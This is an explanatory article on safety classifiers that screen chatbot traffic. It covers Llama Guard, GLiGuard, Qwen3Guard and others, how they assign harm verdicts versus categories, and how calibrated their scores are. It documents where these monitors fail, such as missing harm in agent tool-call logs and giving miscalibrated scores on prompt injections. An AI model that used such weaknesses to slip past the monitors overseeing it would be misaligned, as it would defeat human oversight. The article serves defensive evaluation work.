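# Safety classifiers whose overall verdict is more reliable than the category they name

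## How a safety classifier produces a verdict and names a category

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that judges whether a piece of text breaks a safety policy. Companies run guard models on users' messages to a chatbot, the chatbot's answers, and stored conversations that staff will review later. Most guard models output both an overall verdict on whether the text is harmful in any way and a category label for the kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. A classifier can be good at the verdict but much worse at the label.

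GLiGuard, a small guard model that Fastino Labs released in May 2026, flagged a test message from someone who admires mass murderers for having the nerve to kill and wishes to do the same. The benchmark's annotators had marked the message safe. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLiGuard* that the flag is easier to defend than the annotation, which seems right. But the model labelled the message "hate & discrimination", a category its taxonomy reserves for content that attacks or demeans people over protected characteristics. The message mentions no group defined by such a characteristic, so "violence & weapons", which covers content that glorifies violence, fits far better.

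A wrong category doesn't matter to someone who only wants the message stopped, but other people depend on the label. Zaratiana and colleagues intend it for routing and audit logging. If a company uses it that way and a violent threat is labeled hate speech, the message goes to a hate-speech reviewer instead of a specialist in violent threats, and the log records it as hate speech. Auditors and anyone counting the year's hate speech will use that entry, as will support staff if the writer asks why the message disappeared.

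### Taxonomies, thresholds and error rates

Every guard model works from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories and their definitions. In *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) add guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each category. They note that no standard taxonomy exists. Theirs has six categories. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, use 14 for a classifier that helps teams review logged conversations, and *HaloGuard1 Gen 4B*, another recent guard model, has 29.

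The taxonomy determines which labelling errors are possible. Llama Guard has a single category for violence and hate, so GLiGuard's mistake over the mass-murder message could not occur there. Categories within one taxonomy also overlap. Iris Content Guard has one category for fraud and another for illegal activities, although most fraud is illegal. Inan and colleagues handle overlap with a rule that "criminal planning" applies only to content that no other category covers. A plan to assault someone therefore belongs under violence and hate, even though assault is a crime.

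A multilabel classifier can assign several categories to one item, or none. Other classifiers, such as HaloGuard, name a single "primary" category. A request for help blackmailing a former partner with stolen intimate photographs plausibly breaks rules on privacy, coercion and sexual offences at once, but a single label can record only one of these.

A safety classifier usually computes an overall score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. Iris Content Guard flags an item at 0.5 or above by default. The smaller HaloGuard model, *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, uses a tuned threshold of 0.65. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

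Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120, and 90 of those are harmful. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe messages that it flags, is 30 out of 900, or about 3.3%. Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 is about 82%.

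None of these numbers depends on which category the classifier names. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful messages are fraud, and the classifier flags 18 of them but labels only 12 of those 18 as fraud. Category detection, the share of harmful items of a given kind that the classifier flags under any label, is 90% for fraud. Category attribution, the share of those flagged items that get the right label, is 67%. If the classifier had labeled all 18 messages "self-harm", recall would still be 90%.

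Published detection results are easy to mistake for attribution results. NVIDIA's page for the later model Llama Guard 4 gives recall and false-positive rates averaged over 13 safety categories with equal weight, but these figures measure whether the model correctly flags content as safe or unsafe, not whether it names the right category. Inan and colleagues were explicit about a similar choice. To compare their model with moderation services that return one score per category, they used each service's highest category score as its overall score and did not check whether that category was correct. This method is sensible for measuring a verdict, but it gives full credit for a correct flag with the wrong category.

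### Independent category scores: Iris Content Guard and DuoGuard

Iris Content Guard has no separate output for "harmful". The network reads the conversation up to the end of the message under review. A final layer then converts the network's internal state at that point into 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category, with one such layer for user requests and another for the assistant's responses. The scores are independent, which means that they need not add up to 1 and that several can be high together. The overall score is simply the highest of them:

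s = max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₄), with a flag whenever s ≥ t,

where p₁ to p₁₄ are the category scores and t is the threshold. This is the same as flagging an item whenever any category reaches t.

DuoGuard, a smaller multilingual classifier, works the same way with 12 categories. The code in its model card, *DuoGuard 0.5B*, takes the highest of the 12 probabilities and prints "UNSAFE" if it passes the threshold. Mozilla.ai supports DuoGuard in its guardrail software, and its documentation page *DuoGuard* applies the equivalent rule that a text is valid only if no category passes. One of the 12 categories is for jailbreak prompts, which are messages that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, so it identifies a technique regardless of the harm the technique is used for.

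The training behind these scores matters for what the maximum means. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained DuoGuard with a separate yes-or-no loss for each category. For one item the loss is

−Σ [y꜀ log p꜀ + (1 − y꜀) log(1 − p꜀)],

summed over the 12 categories, where y꜀ is 1 if the item belongs to category c and 0 otherwise. A safe item has 0 in every category. The loss pushes each score towards its own label, and the maximum never gets a target of its own.

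When a classifier uses its highest category score as the overall score, uncertainty about the category can lower the overall score, even if every category score is an accurate probability. The probability that an item is harmful in at least one way is never lower than the highest category probability, and it can be much higher. For example, suppose a message certainly breaks exactly one of three rules, with equal odds for each. Accurate category scores would each be 0.33, so the overall score would also be 0.33, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the message even though it is certain to be harmful. Overlapping categories reduce this problem in practice, because one item can belong to several and their scores often rise together.

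### A safe/unsafe output combined with categories: GLiGuard

GLiGuard has a separate output for the verdict. Its input contains the text under review and the names of the tasks and all possible labels, and the network scores every label in one pass. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1. The harm categories get independent scores, as in Iris Content Guard. There are 14 of them plus a "benign" label, and any of these labels that reaches 0.5 counts as predicted.

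A fixed rule then combines the two outputs. The final verdict is unsafe if the safe/unsafe output is "unsafe" or if the category output contains anything other than "benign". The category output can therefore change the verdict only from safe to unsafe.

| Safe/unsafe output | Category output | Final verdict | What produced the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | violence | unsafe | either output would have been enough |
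| unsafe | benign | unsafe | the safe/unsafe output alone |
| safe | violence | unsafe | the category output alone |
| safe | benign | safe | no flag |

Zaratiana and colleagues measured how much the category output contributes to the verdict. Over five benchmarks of user prompts, average F1 was 87.0 with the safe/unsafe output alone and 87.7 with the combined rule. Some benchmarks changed more. On HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, F1 rose from 95.8 to 99.0 because the categories caught harmful prompts that the safe/unsafe output had missed. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0. Since the rule can only add flags, the drop must come from false alarms. For chatbot responses, the average was 82.7 either way. With a further rule, which also flags any prompt with a detected jailbreak strategy, the average for prompts was 87.3, and they left that rule out of the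 default.

If no label reaches 0.5, GLiGuard uses the label with the highest score. Under the rule above, a "violence" score of 0.3 is then enough to make a message unsafe, as long as "benign" and the other labels score lower. A log that keeps only the label would not show whether the score was 0.3 or 0.95. GLiGuard can also detect whether a chatbot has refused a request, and if it detects a refusal, it resets the verdict to safe. Because this step changes only the verdict, a log can contain a safe verdict next to a harm category.

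Stream Qwen3Guard, one of the two models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), checks a chatbot's answer token by token as it appears (a token is a word or a piece of one). One output gives a risk level of safe, controversial or unsafe, and another gives the category. The model flags a response once it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, regardless of their categories, and then gives the whole response the category of the second token.

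When training Stream Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team skipped the category part of the loss for every safe item, so the category scores for a safe message have no particular meaning. Because the scores add up to 1, one category always scores highest. The scores therefore estimate the kind of harm on the assumption that there is some. In Iris Content Guard, by contrast, low scores across all 14 categories mean that the message looks safe.

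*ProbGuard 0.6b* outputs "a calibrated risk score and a primary hazard category". Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are positive. In this description, "calibrated" applies only to the risk score.

### Verdict and categories as generated text: Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a language model that writes its judgement as text. Inan and colleagues built it from Llama 2, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Its input contains an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, the numbered categories with their descriptions, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot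 suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the user's question safe and the chatbot's answer unsafe, with the code O3 for criminal planning.

Later versions of Llama Guard use category codes that begin with S. In NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), S11 stands for suicide and self-harm and S12 for sexual content, so "unsafe" followed by "S11,S12" would indicate both.

Llama Guard generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already generated. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in its vocabulary, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as the overall score, before the model generates any category code. If the model writes "unsafe", it then generates the codes based partly on that word. The format requires at least one category, even if none fits the message well.

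The list of codes has no score of its own. To get a score for one category, Inan and colleagues ran the model again with only that category in the input and read the probability of "unsafe" from the first token of the new answer. They used this procedure for all their published per-category results for Llama Guard. Those results show how well the model can judge one category at a time. They do not measure the accuracy of the second line, where the model lists the codes, which an ordinary user would copy into a log.

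The verdict and the generated text can also disagree if a developer applies a threshold to the first token's probability but keeps the text. The sample code for HaloGuard's smaller model computes the safe/unsafe label from the token probabilities with the 0.65 threshold, and separately generates the written answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6, the computed label is "safe", but the written answer begins with "unsafe" and names a category. With a threshold below 0.5, some messages would be labelled "unsafe" while the written answer was "safe" and named no category.

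### Three senses of "the reason"

When a log lists a category as the reason for a flag, "reason" can mean the output that crossed a threshold and triggered the flag, the rule that the content breaks, or the explanation that somebody gives to the user or reviewer. A person establishes which rule the content breaks by reading the message against the policy. The designs above show that one label often cannot stand for all three, although people tend to assume it can.

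When Iris Content Guard flags content at its default setting, the highest-scoring category is always a trigger, because every category has the same threshold of 0.5. If no other category has reached 0.5, lowering the top score below the threshold would remove the flag. If two categories have reached it, either would have been enough, and naming only the higher one is a convention. The top category may not be the trigger if a team sets a different threshold for each category, as Ovalle and colleagues suggest teams may do. For example, suppose fraud scores 0.6 against a threshold of 0.7, while self-harm scores 0.4 against a threshold of 0.3. Self-harm triggers the flag, but a log that records the highest-scoring category will show fraud.

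Even when it is known which category's score triggered a flag, the message may break a different rule. A request for help with a scam can push the score for illegal activities over the threshold while the score for fraud stays just under it. The flag is correct, but the policy has a more specific rule for scams. This happens to a modest share of items in Iris Content Guard's own tests, where at least one category's score passes a fixed threshold for 78.6% of harmful requests and the correct category's score passes it for 75.3%.

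GLiGuard can also flag a message without naming a category. In another of its test messages, someone asks whether to put "it" on a dart or in tea, and would prefer food or drink because that looks less suspicious. The published label for this apparent poisoning is just "unsafe". A human reader can name a rule that the message breaks, but the classifier's output does not connect that rule to whatever triggered the flag. The mass-murder message does have a category, but the label alone does not show whether the category produced the flag or only accompanied an "unsafe" from the other output. Both raw outputs are needed to tell.

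Llama Guard writes its verdict before it names a category, so the written category cannot have caused the verdict. But the network may well have registered the kind of harm before it wrote the first word, in which case the category code on the second line reports something that did influence the verdict. The training data encourage this. Inan and colleagues took some harmful examples, deleted every violated category from the input, and changed the correct answer to "safe". If a model has learned from these examples, its verdict must depend on which categories are listed.

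The objection shows that the kind of harm can affect the verdict, but not that the code on the second line names the kind that did. It also suggests a way to check, which is to delete the named category from the input and run the model again. If the answer changes to "safe", the verdict depended on that category. If it remains "unsafe", either another category was sufficient or the model has not learned to keep to the list. Even a clear result identifies only what triggered the verdict, and someone still has to read the rule to decide whether the message breaks it.

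The platform usually writes the explanation by turning the classifier's category code into a sentence, sometimes because the law requires it to give reasons. The wording determines whether that sentence is a claim about the classifier's output or about the message itself. If a classifier labeled a message admiring mass murderers as hate speech, it would be true to tell the sender "Our system flagged your message as hate speech", but false to say "Your message broke our rule against hate speech".

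## Calibration of the overall verdict: definition and evidence

A safety classifier's overall score is calibrated if it matches how often the content really is harmful. Let S be the score of a message picked at random, and let Y be its true label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Perfect calibration means

P(Y = 1 | S = u) = u

for every score u. A company with a calibrated classifier can predict its own error rate. If it blocks 50 messages that all score 0.8, it should expect about ten of them to be harmless.

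The "true" label is only the label annotators gave under some policy. By that standard, GLiGuard's flag on the message admiring mass murderers counts as an error.

### Expected calibration error

Two messages rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers sort messages into groups with similar scores, often ten groups of equal width. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group:

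ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |yᵢ − sᵢ|

Here N is the number of messages, nᵢ is the number in group i, sᵢ is their average score and yᵢ is the share of them that is harmful. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 messages, sorted here into just three groups:

| Score group | Messages | Average score | Harmful messages | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 0.05 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
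| High | 100 | 0.95 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.075. Some papers would write this as 7.5%.

The gap in the high group is much larger than 0.075. A company would block the messages in this group, but a quarter of them are harmless, although their average score implies that only one in twenty would be. The group barely affects the ECE because it contains only 100 messages. Most real traffic is safe, so a classifier can have a low ECE on it and still give inflated scores to the messages it flags.

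Many papers use a slightly different version of ECE, which compares the classifier's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy. Confidence is s for a verdict of "harmful" and 1 − s for a verdict of "harmless", so a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence that the message is harmless. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose 100 messages score 0.9 and all of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and 20 of those are harmful. Each group's score is off by 0.10, so the first version gives an ECE of 0.10. The second version pools all 200 messages, because the classifier is 90% confident in each verdict. It is right about 180 of them, or 90%, so the two groups' errors cancel out and the ECE is zero.

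### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated. If 10% of messages are harmful and a classifier gives every message a score of 0.10, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5, and its scores don't help a moderator decide which message to read first.

A classifier can also rank messages in nearly the right order while its scores are far off as probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

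In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) on a dataset in which half the prompts were prompt injections (attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input). Its AUROC was excellent, at 0.968, but its ECE was 0.474 because most of its scores were far too low.

With calibrated scores, a company could accept every prompt that scores below 0.15 and, on average, fewer than 15% of the accepted prompts would be attacks. When Messoudi and Mansar applied that rule, Qwen3Guard accepted every benign prompt, but 47.8% of the prompts it accepted were attacks, which is hardly better than having no filter. They then used labelled examples from the same dataset to choose a new threshold, without changing the model or its ranking. With the new threshold, the model accepted 93.1% of benign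 prompts, and 13.5% of the prompts it accepted were attacks.

### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number T, the temperature. The log-odds of a score s are

z = ln(s / (1 − s))

and the new score is

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

T is fitted once, by choosing the value that makes the labels on a set of examples most probable. If the classifier was overconfident, T is above 1 and pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.05 becomes 0.19.

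Temperature scaling changes no verdict at a threshold of 0.5. It divides a score's log-odds by T, and a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 and every other score stays on the same side of it. Verdicts can change at other thresholds. The smaller HaloGuard model uses 0.65, and with T = 2 a score of 0.70 would fall to 0.60, so a message that had been flagged would pass. To keep the old verdicts, a company would have to lower the threshold to about 0.58.

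Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a moderator's review queue would stay the same. It also can't correct a classifier whose scores are all too high, because it fits only one number and can't lower the scores above 0.5 without raising those below.

### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They rescaled each model's probabilities for its two possible verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", to add up to 1.

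They tested only the harmful/harmless verdict because guard models and datasets use different taxonomies, which makes category predictions hard to compare. They also argued that the verdict matters more, since a wrong verdict can let harmful content reach users. Both reasons are fair, but they leave open whether the categories can be trusted. The later guard-model studies described below also measured calibration only for the verdict. Category calibration needs its own measures, which are covered later.

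Liu and colleagues describe an ECE above 0.10 as generally poor, and every classifier's average exceeded that. On users' prompts, average ECE ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. On chatbots' responses, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280. The classifiers were typically overconfident. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

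The averages also hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of plainly harmful requests, and 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The original Llama Guard was well calibrated on OpenAI's dataset, at 0.090, but very poorly calibrated on HarmBench's prompts, at 0.681. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. On answers to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 when the answers came from Llama 2 and 0.494 when they came from Solar. These subsets were small, but they suggest that a guard's calibration can change when a company switches to a new chatbot.

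One experiment suggests a cause. Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's response with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked, and had three versions of Llama Guard judge it. Llama Guard 3's score for the response still depended partly on the question. On average, it gave the blank response a 63% probability of being safe after a safe question, but only 16% after an unsafe one.

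Temperature scaling helped only a little in this study. Not every dataset had separate labelled examples, so in the main experiment the team fitted the temperature on XSTest and used it on the other datasets. Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 0.227 to 0.194, and WildGuard's on prompts fell from 0.144 to 0.140. MD-Judge got worse, with its average ECE rising from 0.114 to 0.145.

### General-purpose models and guards on the same items

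*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows more clearly what a low ECE does and doesn't imply. It combines about 1,400 items from seven existing datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models chose "flag" or "do not flag" for each item, and their confidence was derived from the probabilities they gave the two options. Four guard models judged the same items, except those from a dataset on everyday morality, which their policies don't cover.

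All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368. The worst was Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 92% of the harmful items but also 85% of the harmless ones. Hu calculated its ECE separately for harmful items (0.030) and harmless ones (0.730). A test that used only harmful content would have made this model look almost perfectly calibrated.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have a high ECE on one class, so these two figures need careful reading. Suppose a classifier flags 100 messages with a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful, as they should be. Its accuracy is 100% on the harmful messages, which differs from its confidence by 0.20, and 0% on the harmless ones, which differs by 0.80. Neither gap is a fault in the score, because a moderator who sees 0.8 doesn't know which class the message belongs to. The separate figures show where Llama's mistakes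 are, but the evidence that it is badly calibrated is its ECE on all items together, 0.368.

Temperature scaling worked much better here than in the 2024 study. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which means that the original scores were far too extreme. Scaling probably worked better because Hu fitted and tested on items from the same pool, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly fitted a temperature on one dataset and applied it to another. Scaling changed no verdicts, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items, though with less confidence.

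OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the benchmark's main ranking, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Anyone choosing a classifier by ECE alone would have picked it over Gemma-2-9B, which had an ECE of 0.168 but missed only 7.5% of harmful items. OLMo's confidence was also a poor guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. If human reviewers took the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma's error rate would fall from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half, while OLMo's error rate on its remaining half would still be 24.7%.

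The dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models. On datasets that didn't overlap with their documented training data, their ECE averaged 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. Even when its "harmless" verdicts are calibrated, a guard with a narrow policy leaves a lot of harm unflagged.

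### Guards with better calibration

Some recent guards do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which is built from a language model that fills in missing words. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first given the label "safe" and then given "unsafe", rather than predicting the label directly. It uses the difference between the two log-likelihoods as the log-odds of the overall score. A short alarming phrase should have less influence on this score because the rest of the text also counts.

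LLaDA-Guard's ECE averaged 0.0875 over seven datasets, the lowest of 13 guards. Llama Guard 3 came second with 0.0951. The largest Qwen3Guard model, which ranked harmful content best, had 0.1384. LLaDA-Guard's ECE varied from 0.019 on one set of chatbot responses to 0.160 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. It was 0.151 on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model predict the label directly, and it detected harm less well. They did not publish the ECE for direct prediction, so it is unclear how much of the good calibration comes from the new scoring method.

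ResponseGuard has the lowest ECE of the guards here. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes it as a 2-billion-parameter guard that reads a request, a response and sometimes an image, and computes a single probability of harm without writing any text. Its ECE was 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced that to 1.5%. Its error rate was 17.2% overall but 5.5% on the half of the cases where it was most confident, so its confidence is a good guide to where its mistakes are.

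Na compared it with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of that guard's scores were at 0 or 1. This is probably because the written reasoning already contains the conclusion, which leaves little doubt about the final word. If every score is 0 or 1, the ECE equals the error rate, because each wrong verdict comes with complete confidence.

Such scores also leave a company almost no room to adjust the threshold. Many companies can tolerate only a few false alarms, and when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Averaging its verdicts over several runs probably wouldn't help much, because when Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same input, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

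Overconfidence is still common elsewhere. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tests general vision-language models as safety classifiers without extra training. With a typical wording of the instruction, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points in all 14 model-dataset combinations. Extra training can reduce the problem without removing it. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training for robustness to changes of wording cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers, but the ECE of the larger Llama Guard 3 model was still about 0.23.

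### Why the figures for Qwen3Guard disagree

Several teams have tested Qwen3Guard, with results ranging from very good to very poor. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) used it as the starting point for a new guard, and *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) used it as a baseline for predicting harm before a chatbot has finished its answer. All the rows below except the last are for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

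| Study | What Qwen3Guard judged | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and responses, eight tests | 0.021 to 0.093 |
| Pham and colleagues | Records of AI agents' actions, and custom policies, three tests | 0.395 to 0.492 |
| Lek and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and responses, seven datasets | 0.033 to 0.344 |
| Messoudi and Mansar | Two sets of ordinary prompts | 0.085 and 0.277 |
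| Messoudi and Mansar | Prompt injections | 0.474 |
| Huang and colleagues | The first ten tokens of a response | 0.138 to 0.266 |

Part of the spread comes from the content. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on prompts and responses, and it performs poorly on an agent's log of tool calls. On one such test its F1 was below 10%, and it missed nearly all the harm, usually with high confidence. Pham and colleagues reduced the ECE on their three unfamiliar tests to between 0.059 and 0.100 by retraining the model on 1,000 cases, each written out in several formats, with a penalty for overconfidence. When they replaced the penalty with temperature scaling, the ECE was between 0.123 and 0.224. Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar data, which matters most when a company starts to use a classifier on its own traffic.

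Different content can't be the whole explanation, though. For the same small model on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues found an ECE of 0.045 and Lek and colleagues found 0.288. The F1 scores also differ, at 78.8% and 66.1%, so the two teams didn't get the same verdicts from the model.

Two studies probably found opposite errors in Qwen3Guard's scores because they treated its middle label, "controversial", differently when reducing its verdicts to safe or unsafe. Lek and colleagues used the model's strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. In that mode it flagged about 32% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and its scores on them were too high. Messoudi and Mansar used only the probability of the word "unsafe", so "controversial" added nothing to the score. On one of their sets of ordinary prompts, 38.4% of the prompts that scored below 0.15 were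 harmful, so those scores were too low.

In a different test, Huang and colleagues stopped a chatbot after ten tokens, had it finish the answer 16 times, and measured the proportion of answers that a judge model considered unsafe. A classifier does well if its score matches this proportion. Qwen3Guard's developers designed the version in this comparison to judge text already written, and ten harmless opening tokens can precede a harmful answer, so a poor result here is weak evidence of poor calibration on finished responses.

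The two studies also used different formulas. Messoudi and Mansar compared scores with the share of harmful items. Pham and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy, so errors on harmful and safe verdicts can cancel out.

### Checking calibration for each deployment

A developer's assurance that a score is calibrated is not sufficient evidence that it is. Jev is a commercial "System One" model, which returns a score for a decision instead of generating text, and its maker advertises the scores as calibrated probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar found an ECE of 0.034 on one set of ordinary prompts, which supports the claim, and 0.183 on another. When every prompt scoring below 0.15 was accepted, harmful prompts made up 3.3% of those accepted from the first set and 20.8% from the second. Across all the models, datasets and limits they tested, including some tasks unrelated to safety, trusting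 the score in this way broke the chosen limit in 42% of measurable cases.

The overall verdict can therefore be well calibrated, but this depends on the classifier, how its score is read and the kind of content. Calibration is also untested for some designs. The comparisons by Liu and colleagues, Hu, and Lek and colleagues left out Iris Content Guard and DuoGuard, which use the highest category score as the overall score. That score can be too low when the category is uncertain.

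A company can check its own classifier by labelling a random sample of its traffic and comparing the labels with the scores, using the same software settings and threshold as in daily use. The sample doesn't have to be huge. With 850 labelled prompts, Messoudi and Mansar estimated Qwen3Guard's ECE at between 0.068 and 0.106 with 95% confidence. With 250 agent records, the range for Jev was 0.064 to 0.141, too wide to tell good calibration from mediocre. If a company blocks only a small share of its traffic, a random sample will contain very few blocked messages, so the company should label extra ones and examine them separately.

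## Why the verdict can be right when the category is wrong

The overall verdict depends only on whether a message breaks any rule in the taxonomy, so it can be right even when the classifier names the wrong category. For example, if a classifier labels a fraudulent message "illegal trade", its verdict is still correct because both categories count as harmful.

Let y₁ to yₖ be the correct answers for k categories, each 1 if the message breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't. The correct verdict is

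Y = max(y₁, …, yₖ),

which is 1 if the message breaks at least one rule. The annotators of *BeaverTails* (2023) worked in this order: they judged each question and answer against 14 harm categories and then settled the overall safety label. Moving a 1 from one category to another leaves Y unchanged. A test that checks only Y therefore can't detect that a classifier confuses two kinds of harm, and training on Y alone can't correct it.

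A category label can't be more reliable than the verdict, though. Every fraudulent message is harmful, so among the messages that a classifier labels "fraud", the share that really are fraud can't exceed the share that are harmful. In general,

P(label is right) = P(message is harmful) × P(label is right, given that the message is harmful).

A calibrated overall score estimates only the first factor. Anyone who reads it as confidence in the label assumes that the second factor is 1.

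### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 messages an overall score of 0.8, and 800 of them are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated for these messages. Of the harmful ones, 600 are fraud and 200 are illegal trade, and none is both. The classifier also names one category for every message:

| What the message is | Labelled "fraud" | Labelled "illegal trade" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
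| Fraud | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Illegal trade | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The verdict is right for 80% of the messages. The label "fraud" is right for 480 of 730 messages (66%), and "illegal trade" for 100 of 270 (37%).

A reviewer who sees "illegal trade, 0.8" will probably take it to mean an 80% chance of illegal trade. The real chance is below 40%, and a message with this label is more likely to be fraud (44%).

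Checking the verdict separately for each label wouldn't reveal the problem, because 79% of the messages labelled "fraud" and 81% of those labelled "illegal trade" are harmful. Recalibrating the overall score wouldn't help either, because it is already accurate. Accurate scores for the labels would be 0.66 for "fraud" and 0.37 for "illegal trade", and a company could find them only by having people check the categories as well as the verdicts.

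### Why good category scores don't guarantee a good overall score

The reverse problem affects classifiers that calculate the verdict from category scores. Let p₁ to pₖ be the true probabilities that a particular message breaks each rule, given everything in the message. Then

max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ P(at least one rule broken) ≤ p₁ + … + pₖ,

and the probability in the middle can't exceed 1 either. The lower bound holds because a message that breaks the likeliest rule has broken at least one. The upper bound holds because the sum counts a message twice if it breaks two rules, so it can be too high but never too low.

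Iris Content Guard and DuoGuard use the highest category score as the overall score, which is the lowest that the probability of at least one harm could be. If each of Iris Content Guard's 14 categories had a probability of 0.05, the overall score would be 0.05, but the probability of at least one harm could be anything from 0.05 to 0.70. If the categories were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.51.

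Two categories are enough to show what the scores leave out. Take 100 messages, each with a score of 0.4 for fraud and 0.4 for illegal trade, and suppose that both scores are accurate, so 40 messages are fraud and 40 are illegal trade. If the same 40 messages break both rules, 40 are harmful, and the highest category score, 0.4, is also the right overall score. If no message breaks both rules, 80 are harmful. The overall score is then half what it should be, and a threshold of 0.5 lets all 80 through. The category scores are the same in both cases. They don't show how often the two harms occur together, which is the last term in

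P(either) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both).

The highest category score can also be too high if the category scores are calibrated only on average. Suppose 200 messages score 0.5 for fraud, and 100 of them are fraud. Half of the messages also score 0.9 for illegal trade, and 90 of those are illegal trade. The other half score 0 for illegal trade, and none of them is. Both categories are perfectly calibrated. But if all 100 fraudulent messages are in the first half, the messages in the second half have an overall score of 0.5 even though none of them is harmful.

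A separate output for the verdict avoids this dependence, but the verdict can then contradict the categories. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses, with six category outputs and a separate safe/unsafe output. In a test on 43,075 items, the safe/unsafe output was "unsafe" for 4.19% of items although no category reached its threshold, and "safe" for 0.70% although a category did. The first figure was 10% on one set of texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and 4.6% on another.

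An "unsafe" verdict can be reasonable even when no category is above the threshold, since several moderate probabilities can add up to a high one. If the verdict and the categories use the same threshold, a "safe" verdict with a category above it is inconsistent, because a message can't be more likely to be fraud than to be harmful. Tan and colleagues point out that using the highest category score as the verdict would remove every contradiction, but they kept the separate verdict output because it improved F1.

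### Overlapping rules and single labels

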